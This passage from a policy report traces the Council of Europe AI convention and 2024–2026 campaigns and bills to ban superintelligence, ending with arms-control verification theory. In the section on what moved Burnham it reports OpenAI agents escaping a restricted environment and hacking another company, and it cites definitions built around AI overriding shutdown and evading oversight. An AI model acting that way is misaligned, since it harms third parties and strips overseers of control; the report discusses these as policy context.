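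It is less clear who pressed for the exemptions on security and defence. The EU had its own reasons to accept them. Its member states keep sole responsibility for national security, and the AI Act also exempts systems used only for that purpose, according to an EU text published by EU Monitor. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work. Ævarsdóttir did not think this justified the defence exemption, because the European Convention on Human Rights still applies when armed forces violate people's rights.

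### What the Assembly asked for and what the treaty contains

The table sets the Assembly's requests of 2020 and 2024 beside the final treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024).

| The Assembly's request | The treaty |
|---|---|
| A binding convention, open to states outside Europe | Binding once in force. Non-members that took part can sign, and others can join later by invitation |
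| Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life | General duties on all three, but most research on unreleased systems is outside the treaty |
| Democratic oversight of large AI companies | Each party applies the treaty's principles to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |
| Limits on the use of AI for national security and defence | Parties need not apply the treaty to national security, and it does not cover defence |
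| A duty to set up ways to ban or limit uses that violate rights | A duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| An independent and proactive oversight body | National bodies that each party chooses, and a conference of the parties that can make recommendations |
| A role for national parliaments in checking compliance | No provision |

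The treaty's effect depends heavily on who uses the AI. If a welfare office uses a program to decide who receives benefits, and the program could significantly affect people's rights, the government must make sure that applicants can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. If a bank uses a similar program to refuse loans, the applicant's protection depends on how the government has chosen to deal with companies' use of AI. An intelligence agency's program can fall outside the treaty, although other human rights law still applies to it.

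Governments state their choice about companies in a declaration, which they can change at any time. Norway and the EU have said they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

For advanced AI, the research exemption may matter as much as the choice over companies. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could probably train a very powerful model without coming under the treaty until it tested or released the model. The agreement that the European Parliament requested in 2026, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, would need to cover that earlier stage.

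Enforcement is weak. Each party must report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports must cover what the party has done about companies, but Ævarsdóttir pointed out that they need not cover its use of the national security exemption. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding and it has no inspectors. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

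The Assembly had a last chance to influence the text when the ministers sent it the finished draft on 20 March 2024 and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. On 18 April the Assembly approved one by 66 votes to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2024), welcomed the treaty but called its treatment of companies a "significant loophole". It proposed eleven amendments, but none tried to close that loophole, because Ævarsdóttir considered it unrealistic to reopen the deal.

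None of the eleven amendments appears in the treaty's articles. The rejected changes included protection for whistleblowers and a mention of "free and fair elections", neither of which would have affected armies or intelligence agencies much. The ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April, 12 days after the Assembly's vote, and the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. The states had no reason to reopen a delicate compromise, because the Assembly could not block the treaty even with a unanimous vote.

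### The position in late 2026

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month.

By 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament gave its consent, with 74 members abstaining.

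The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from member states such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. If all four had arrived in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027. Moldova, Canada and Israel said in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

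The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In October 2026 the Dutch database still listed it as a signatory that had not ratified the treaty. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the treaty was in force and if every existing party agreed to invite it. Russia was also absent, because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

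The treaty has completed four of the six stages. It could enter into force, since only a few small or medium-sized states need to ratify it, but it is much less likely to bind the great powers.

### What a standing organisation changes

The Council of Europe's permanent institutions made it easier to turn a parliamentary request into a treaty text. The ministers already met regularly and answered the Assembly in writing, so they could not simply ignore its request, as national governments often do. The organisation also had long experience of writing treaties and staff who could prepare a draft. Supporters did not have to persuade states to create a new forum. The negotiating committee could also vote, whereas a single state could hold up the talks in Geneva over procedure.

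The process was still not especially fast. The ministers adopted the AI convention 43 months after the Assembly asked for it, while the UN General Assembly approved the convention on weather weapons 41 months after the Senate voted for Pell's resolution. The weather talks had no standing European organisation behind them, but they included the two countries with the largest weather programmes. The AI negotiations had no equivalent because China did not take part.

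The treaty also restricts little that the great powers value. The United States signed only after the other negotiators had dropped the general duty to cover companies. The treaty excludes military AI and lets governments exempt intelligence work. The rest is still useful, because police forces, courts and welfare offices can do serious harm with AI, and many countries have no law that deals with it. But a great power gives up much less by letting people challenge official decisions than it would by limiting its strongest models.

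Supporters reply that the treaty is a framework that states can tighten later. Its preamble says that further instruments may supplement it. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe official who had pushed for stronger rules on companies and security, argued that the conference of the parties could develop the convention over time. In comments that Ævarsdóttir quotes, he pointed to similar committees that had helped the organisation's treaties on data protection and cybercrime become "effective global benchmarks". States could also extend the treaty's principles to companies by changing their declarations, without new negotiations.

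The data protection treaty shows that this can work, but slowly. Its modernised version covers data that governments process for national security, with some exceptions, which is more than the AI convention does. But in 2017 the treaty's committee complained that the modernisation was still unfinished six years after it began.

Tightening the AI convention itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A separate protocol would avoid that veto, but it would bind only the states that joined it, so those most reluctant to restrict their companies could stay out. The committee that oversees the treaty had no protocol on its agenda when it first met in April 2026. It spent much of the meeting on guidance for buying AI systems and assessing their risks.

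## Calls to ban superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover most research on unreleased systems. Since late 2024, legislators in Britain, Canada, the United States and the European Parliament have pressed governments to do more about the most advanced AI, and many of them want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. By early December 2026, no group of states had agreed to negotiate such a ban. The nearest thing to a result came in Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international deal on AI safety on 30 November, less than three months after his government rejected a bill to ban superintelligence.

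### The British statement and the Lords debates

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, began collecting British legislators' signatures for its *Campaign Statement* in December 2024. The *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but does not define superintelligence or mention a ban or a treaty. The signatories call only for Britain to keep an earlier promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

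The published list has 120 different names, made up of 44 MPs, 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from a wide range of parties, including the Conservative former minister John Whittingdale, Labour's Anneliese Dodds, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the Green MP Carla Denyer. But the MPs are only about 7 percent of the House of Commons, and the devolved legislatures have no vote on British treaties.

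Some signatories went further in the Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes the official record.

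The government's answers were cautious. In the January debate Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, described the Council of Europe's convention as a way to set an international baseline. On 3 February Lord Leong told Baroness Berger, another of the signatories, that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). The government would "legislate where necessary", but without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive (transcript on Westminster Brief, 2026). In July, the month Burnham took office, the government told the Lords about a bill on "regulation for growth" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

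### A public statement and a Canadian demand for a treaty

In a public statement in October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support. A draft congressional bill dated 24 March 2026 would have halted the construction of new AI data centres. The bill's text, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026), quotes the statement among the reasons for acting.

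ControlAI's Canadian campaign, which published its statement in June 2026, asks for much more than the British one. Its *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent systems as those that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The signatories want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits the development of such systems. Ronald Reagan often used that phrase about arms treaties with the Soviet Union. The statement does not explain how the verification would work.

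The Canadian list names nine MPs and four senators. Three of the MPs are Liberals, four are Conservatives and one is an independent. Two of the Liberals, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, have served in the cabinet. The ninth MP, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the list represents more than 13 supporters. His signature is the closest to a party position, which can outlast an individual member's interest in the subject.

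### Alex Sobel's bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, another signatory of the British statement, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The campaign's draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security because it can defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A program that outperformed every living mathematician would not meet this test unless it could also threaten the authorities, but a much narrower hacking system might.

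Nobody can safely apply that test by building the system first, so the draft also restricts what its authors regard as steps towards superintelligence:

- **Computing power.** The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers, who would have to record who uses their AI computing capacity, how much and for what purpose, and report regularly on how they share it out.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against models becoming better at hacking, acquiring money, developing dangerous technologies or manipulating people into serious harm. The rules cover models that can do these things without meaningful human direction.
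- **AI that develops AI.** It would be a crime to pursue systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research while setting or shaping its aims and methods themselves, unless a person approves these before each important stage.

An individual who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its models and equipment destroyed. The same penalties would apply to banned automated research, even if it never produced a superintelligent system.

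The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban. The treaty should include verification, enforcement and measures to persuade countries outside it to join. Ministers would have to convene, alone or jointly, at least one ministerial meeting every six months. They would also have to report to Parliament every year, setting out the government's negotiating aims in the first report. A minister who tried but failed to get a treaty would still comply with the law. However, ministers could not let the request lapse, as governments can with an ordinary parliamentary resolution.

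The draft singles out only Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for talks. Ministers could talk to China if they considered it appropriate. This priority is odd because the treaty would achieve little without China, but the drafters may have chosen governments they thought Britain could influence.

### The letter to Burnham and the government's refusal

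On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that they hoped to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

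The letter was a stricter test of support than the earlier statement, because signing it meant endorsing a particular bill as well as international action. Only about one in twenty members of the two Houses signed it. The government replied that it did not support the bill and did not consider it the right approach.

The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. Government opposition makes passage even less likely. Sobel argued on PoliticsHome that the bill would force the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". He said ControlAI's earlier call for regulation had more than 125 supporters, and he wanted AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency.

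### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a similar bill on 3 September. They had not released the full text, and it was unclear how much support it would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which is on the left of the Democratic Party. The cause may have some appeal beyond that group, since Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both campaigned against data centres.

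*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, according to Sanders and Casar's published summary, covers systems that meet either of two definitions. The first includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second includes systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

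The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban differently. In it, the ban covers systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems with dangerous abilities, such as overriding a command to shut down. In the summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of those abilities. A company would need to know which version applied, because a model that equals people at many tasks is much closer to existing products than one that surpasses them.

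The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, and to use export controls and other measures, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But like earlier congressional requests, this clause probably could not force a president to open negotiations.

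### The European Parliament resolution

The European Parliament's vote on 12 November 2026 was the only one of these endorsements to win a majority in a chamber. MEPs passed the resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times, they want the EU to take the lead on an agreement that is modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and covers technologies that affect society as well as global security.

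Most of the resolution is about other subjects, including AI in elections and public administration, new rights to protect people's identity and likeness, and an "AI observatory" to advise Parliament's committees. An MEP who cared only about election interference had good reason to vote for the resolution, so the 405 votes don't measure support for a treaty.

The committee draft is somewhat tentative about the treaty. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the centre-right European People's Party, presented the draft, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (European Parliament, 2026), in March. One paragraph compares AI with nuclear technology in the mid-twentieth century and describes the timely negotiation of a global AI treaty as a requirement of responsible governance. The next paragraph calls only for further consideration of a global framework or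 convention, and the explanatory note favours "further reflection". The draft does not mention superintelligence.

In April, MEPs discussed a possible international convention with members of national parliaments, according to the programme for the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). National legislators matter because their governments would have to authorise any EU negotiations. The draft resolution ends by sending the text to the Council and the Commission, with no deadline for a reply.

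Some EU governments took a similar position soon afterwards. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should initiate an international agreement on AI safety, and his Estonian colleague stressed the need for a global understanding of the risks. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises a Politico report, links these statements to new warnings from the AI company Anthropic and does not mention Parliament's vote. Germany's digital minister, however, was concerned that Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models.

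### How the definitions would work

| Text | Definition of superintelligence | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| British statement, from December 2024 | None | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Public statement, October 2025 | None in the demand itself | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Canadian statement, June 2026 | Systems that can compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability | Negotiate a verified international ban |
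| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Systems that can seriously damage British security by overcoming the authorities | A ban at home and a duty to seek one worldwide |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Systems that match or exceed people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity | A ban, a pause on advanced AI and international agreements |
| European Parliament resolution, November 2026 | None in the committee draft | An international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation |

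These definitions depend on what a system could do, which regulators may not know until someone has built it. The British draft partly addresses this problem by relying on earlier signs. A company could break the law through recklessness, and the court would presume a substantial risk if the company's work had materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills. Ministers could specify which tests and thresholds count as evidence of such an improvement.

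That answer creates a second problem, because the earlier restrictions could catch much ordinary work. Better general reasoning often makes a model better at hacking too. A firm that trained a system to autonomously find and exploit weaknesses in networks could break the law even if it sold the system only to defenders, since the draft rules out good intentions as a defence to the main offence. The ban would also bind the government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the latest Budget put another £500 million into work that includes testing frontier AI and AI-powered cyber defences, and some of that work might improve models' hacking skills.

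The bill includes sensible limits. A hacking tool falls outside the rules if a person really directs the important steps, and the precautions that ministers prescribe must be proportionate to the risk. Every six months ministers would have to review the published assessment that justifies those precautions. But much of the bill's effect would depend on rules that the Home Secretary had not yet written. The campaign's draft also contains mistakes that a committee would need to correct. For example, the fine for ignoring the precautions is tied to a subsection on the minister's reviews, which creates no offence.

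The American definition is probably too broad for a ban on superintelligence alone. AI systems already match people at many cognitive tasks, so a court could decide that some existing products meet it. Sanders and Casar might accept that result, since they want to pause advanced AI development anyway. But a government negotiating a treaty would need to tell other countries which existing models they would have to destroy.

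The Canadian definition has the opposite weakness. It describes a danger but provides no way to recognise it in a particular model. That is enough for a letter asking for negotiations, and the landmine and nuclear campaigns also left much of the technical detail to diplomats. But antipersonnel mines already existed and anyone could examine them, whereas the parties to a superintelligence treaty would have to agree on which unfinished systems were getting too close to superintelligence.

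### Enforcing a ban in one country

Most of the largest AI companies are outside Britain, and the British draft covers only activities carried out in substantial part in the United Kingdom. A company could move its research elsewhere, and the law would not apply to rivals already working abroad. The ban could therefore reduce research and investment in Britain without delaying superintelligence by much.

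The strongest reply is that a national ban could help start a treaty. Belgium banned antipersonnel mines in 1995, two years before most governments agreed to do so, and was then in a better position to press others. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has more to restrict than a country with no leading laboratory. The comparison with Belgium is limited, because Belgium did not have to persuade a leading producer of mines to stop when doing so might give a rival a permanent advantage.

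Inside Britain, inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require a company to let them test its AI systems. They could also stop the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. A government that suspected a serious and growing risk could order a company to stop work for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule, and could then renew the order.

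None of these powers would help Britain inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. An international version would need other states' consent, and in 1997 the US Senate insisted that inspectors obtain a warrant if a chemical company refused them entry. The British draft requires arrangements that give a "reasonable degree of assurance", which leaves room to negotiate, but diplomats would still have to settle the hardest question, which arrangements would provide that assurance.

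### The Manchester Compact

Burnham first responded in September, when he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. On 30 November he told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of select committees, that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, he said that "nations must urgently come together to draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI.

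He proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how companies manage those risks. AI should serve the public good, particularly in science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

| Subject | Manchester Compact, as proposed | ControlAI's draft bill |
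|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | No ban, but humans must be able to detect problems and intervene | A crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison |
| AI that develops AI | Burnham warns of the danger but has announced no specific limit | A crime if people do not approve its aims and methods at each important stage |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Suppliers record who uses their computing power, and concealing information is a crime |
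| Outside checks | Independent experts | Government inspectors with powers to enter premises and test systems |
| International form | An agreement among G20 members, with new standards | A treaty that bans superintelligence and provides for verification and enforcement |

The first guardrail, which would rule out any system that people could not reliably control, might require states to stop companies from building substantially more capable systems for now. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for such systems. Stopping their development would be close to the conditional ban that Hinton, Bengio and others requested in 2025.

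Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. He told MPs that the outlook was not "all doom", The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes the plan as an attempt to agree on which risks are acceptable while AI development continues, rather than an attempt to stop development.

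Downing Street has not said whether the compact would be legally binding, but Burnham's description in September suggests that it would not be. He recalled how the G20 set up small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to establish principles that each country then put into effect. He said this method had "worked" and promised global principles and standards for AI, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Under this model, any binding rules would come from national laws.

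In 2019 the G20's members adopted AI principles that they expressly called non-binding (Turobov 2025, *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). A non-binding agreement could still be useful if governments wrote its standards into law, and states could act on it quickly because it would need no ratification. But a government could also drop the standards without having to withdraw from a treaty.

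The requested ban has completed only the first of the six stages used for the other cases. The British government has taken up the September letter's call to use its G20 presidency, but for a milder purpose than the signatories wanted, so the second stage is at best partly complete.

### What moved Burnham

The timing suggests that the campaign may deserve some credit. The letter asking Burnham to use the G20 presidency is dated 11 September, and ABC Color reported his promise to do so on 22 September. But Burnham connected that promise to a meeting on AI that King Charles had convened the week before, and the G20 presidency was an obvious opportunity for any British prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI. The letter may have strengthened an idea the government was already considering.

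The summer's security incidents are a more likely reason for the growing attention to AI. In July, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI, working on a safety exercise, got out of their restricted environment and hacked another company to find answers. Bernie Sanders's Senate office cited this incident, along with similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, when it announced the American bill. These events gave legislators in Washington and London concrete examples of systems escaping control, which earlier warnings about superintelligence had lacked.

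In late November a cyberattack took services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The department pays benefits to millions of people, so the attack made AI security an immediate problem for the government, though cyber defence is a separate policy from a ban on superintelligence.

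The AI Security Institute's advice best explains the content of Burnham's November proposal. In its letter, the institute said that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also said that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Burnham quoted the letter to the committee, and his first guardrail responds directly to it.

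He may also have used the letter to justify a decision he had already made. The institute belongs to his government, and he had asked it to publish its advice. As Helmut Schmidt showed in 1978, a leader can welcome outside pressure for a policy he privately favours. But the new advice contained a specific finding about the pace of AI development, so it was probably more than a justification.

The select committees seem to have mattered less. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had taken evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence. That evidence and the debates in the Lords helped keep the subject before Parliament. But Burnham already had a new Cabinet committee on AI to announce and a named proposal for the G20 when he appeared before the Liaison Committee. The MPs gave him a public platform, but little suggests that their questions forced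 him to act.

Two days before the hearing, Burnham asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, what governments should do. Amodei had just published an essay proposing risk assessments, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. The compact is closer to the first three proposals than to Sobel's bill, but it omits measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham has therefore publicly proposed less on pace than Amodei has.

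Public concern probably gave Burnham a further reason to act. He told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office in July. In September he had acknowledged that people worried about how it would change their lives and work. Axios read the American bill as a sign that Sanders, too, saw public demand for tougher measures. These are politicians' judgements of the public mood, and people worried about jobs or cyberattacks do not necessarily want a ban on superintelligence.

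### The United States, China and the G20

The compact needs both the American and Chinese governments, and each has accepted that advanced AI requires some international cooperation. Both countries were among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that even competing nations "must search for global solutions to global problems". China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for collaboration to reduce unintended harm, according to the Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*.

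The Bletchley summit also showed how limited this agreement was. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, and that China did not attend the second day, when Britain brought together a smaller group of countries with "shared values". The Atlantic Council reports that Wu joined closed-door meetings that day, but that the organisers did not acknowledge it at the time. The British government evidently wanted China involved but found it awkward to say so.

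Raimondo's statement is a poor guide to American policy in 2026 because a different administration is now in office. More recent evidence comes from the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, where the Trump administration favoured non-binding guidelines and China said it supported developing rules. A government might judge superintelligence differently from weapons if it came to see superintelligence as a threat to itself.

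The United States already cooperates with Britain on AI security. In September Burnham announced a partnership between the two countries to protect critical infrastructure, and said the AI Security Institute was working closely with the Americans and the leading laboratories. Testing models and defending networks also serve American interests, so Washington can support this work without limiting its own companies. Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world, but China may doubt this of such a close American ally.

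Turobov is more hopeful about the G20. He and his colleagues examined 71 of its official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry between countries. He takes this as evidence that members have kept AI cooperation separate from their other disputes. Another possible reason is that G20 members have to agree on a common text, which lets Washington and Beijing each remove language that accuses them of competing. They can remove limits on their own AI companies in the same way.

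Governments will be able to respond to the British plan before 2027. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, which the United States is hosting in Miami.

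## Great-power incentives and verification compared

Burnham's compact and the proposed ban on superintelligence both need American and Chinese consent. The earlier cases suggest when great powers accept limits on things they value. The table covers all eight cases, with separate rows where a case produced two treaties. Its last column uses the six stages: endorsement (1), adoption by an executive (2), negotiating mandate (3), agreed text (4), entry into force (5) and great powers bound (6).

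| Restriction | Who asked for it | Did the executive take it up? | Value to the great powers | How others could check | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | US Congress | Yes, after resisting the wording | High, but very expensive | Counting ships from outside | 6 |
| Nuclear tests except underground, 1963 | 34 US senators, without a vote | It was already seeking a treaty | Moderate, since underground tests could continue | Fallout samples and instruments abroad | 6 |
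| All nuclear tests, 1996 | US Congress, in a spending law | Yes, under Clinton | High for states still developing warheads | Worldwide monitoring network, with inspections once in force | 4 |
| Weather as a weapon, 1977 | US Senate | Yes, in a narrower form | Low | National intelligence and a complaints procedure | 6, for the US and the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear freeze, 1983 | US House of Representatives | No | Very high | Satellites for launchers, intrusive inspections for factories | 1 |
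| Landmines, 1997 | US Congress and Belgian parliament | Belgium yes, the US only in part | Moderate | Members' own reports, checked by campaigners | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Dutch lower house | It joined the talks but rejected the treaty | Very high | Mostly left to later negotiations | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, talks until 2028 | European Parliament and Belgian Chamber | Not at first; Belgium and others later | High and rising | Very difficult, because the difference can lie in software | Part of 3 |
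| AI and human rights, 2024 | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | Ministers had already begun | Low for the uses it covers | Governments' own reports | 4 |
| Superintelligence, since 2024 | Members in Britain, Canada and the US; European Parliament | Britain has proposed a milder agreement | Potentially very high | Chips and data centres, with unproven methods | 1 and part of 2 |

### The pattern and the exceptions

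The three restrictions that bound great powers left them with most of what they wanted. The naval powers scrapped ships but kept their rank, the nuclear powers went on testing underground, and the US military had little use for rainmaking. Other countries could also see most violations of the naval treaty and the partial test ban from outside the violator's territory. The freeze and the proposed limits on autonomous weapons, by contrast, concern things that governments value highly and can hide. Supporters of the landmine and nuclear weapons bans got their treaties by going ahead without the great powers.

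Rating a weapon's importance after governments have given it up risks circular reasoning, because giving it up makes it look unimportant. The low rating for weather weapons is fairly safe, since American officials doubted their value in secret papers written before the treaty. Battleships are a harder case because the naval powers saw them as the core of a fleet in 1921, so anyone judging by military value alone would have predicted that the powers would fail to agree on limits.

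Several other cases don't fit this pattern well. Both superpowers joined the convention against weather warfare, although nobody had a reliable way to detect a few aircraft seeding clouds. The comprehensive test ban has a working monitoring network but lacks the ratifications needed to enter into force. Nearly all the nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway, which suggests that the holdouts object more to a permanent promise than to a pause. The Council of Europe's AI convention would require little of the great powers, yet none of them is bound by it. A government that loses little by joining a treaty may also gain little, and so have no reason to hurry.

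The table omits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because the freeze campaign had asked for something else. The treaty is still an important exception, because both superpowers gave up mobile missiles that they valued and could hide from satellites. This was possible because they let inspectors in, which governments usually refuse to do.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Militaries used about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Two rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less while keeping the same balance of power, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by opening its bases and factories to inspectors. They argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. A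 visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to know whether it has. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** monitoring must make cheating likely enough to fail that the first state would rather comply.
- **Security:** monitoring must reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

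If each side's own spies and satellites are good enough, the two can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The inspecting state would notice cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty.

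The powers that agreed to naval limits in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 also discussed limits on air and land forces. Those talks failed because aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted them, partly because they would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

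The missile talks of the 1980s show how a deal can become possible. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Officials in Washington then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive plants. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than they would weaken it.

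The theory explains these cases well, but it explains the comprehensive test ban less well. Senators in 1999 also worried about the reliability of American warheads, a worry that no inspection of Russia could settle. Coe and Vaynman also treat each state as a single decision-maker. They defend this by arguing that domestic opposition is a serious obstacle only because the inspections that would satisfy one side's hawks are too intrusive for the other side.

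### A worked example

A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements interact. Let p be the chance that others catch a violation, L the cheating state's loss if they do, and G its gain if they do not. The state complies if:

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

Suppose G is 100 and L is 50. Then 50p must be at least 100 − 100p, so p must be at least two thirds.

Suppose a treaty is worth 20 to a state, but giving inspectors the access they need would mean losing secrecy worth 30. The state would end up 10 worse off, so there is no deal. If a better sensor reduces that loss to 2, the state comes out 18 ahead and can accept.

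The required chance of detection is G / (G + L), so it varies considerably with the weapon and the punishment. These numbers are also invented.

| Situation | G | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 50 | 67% |
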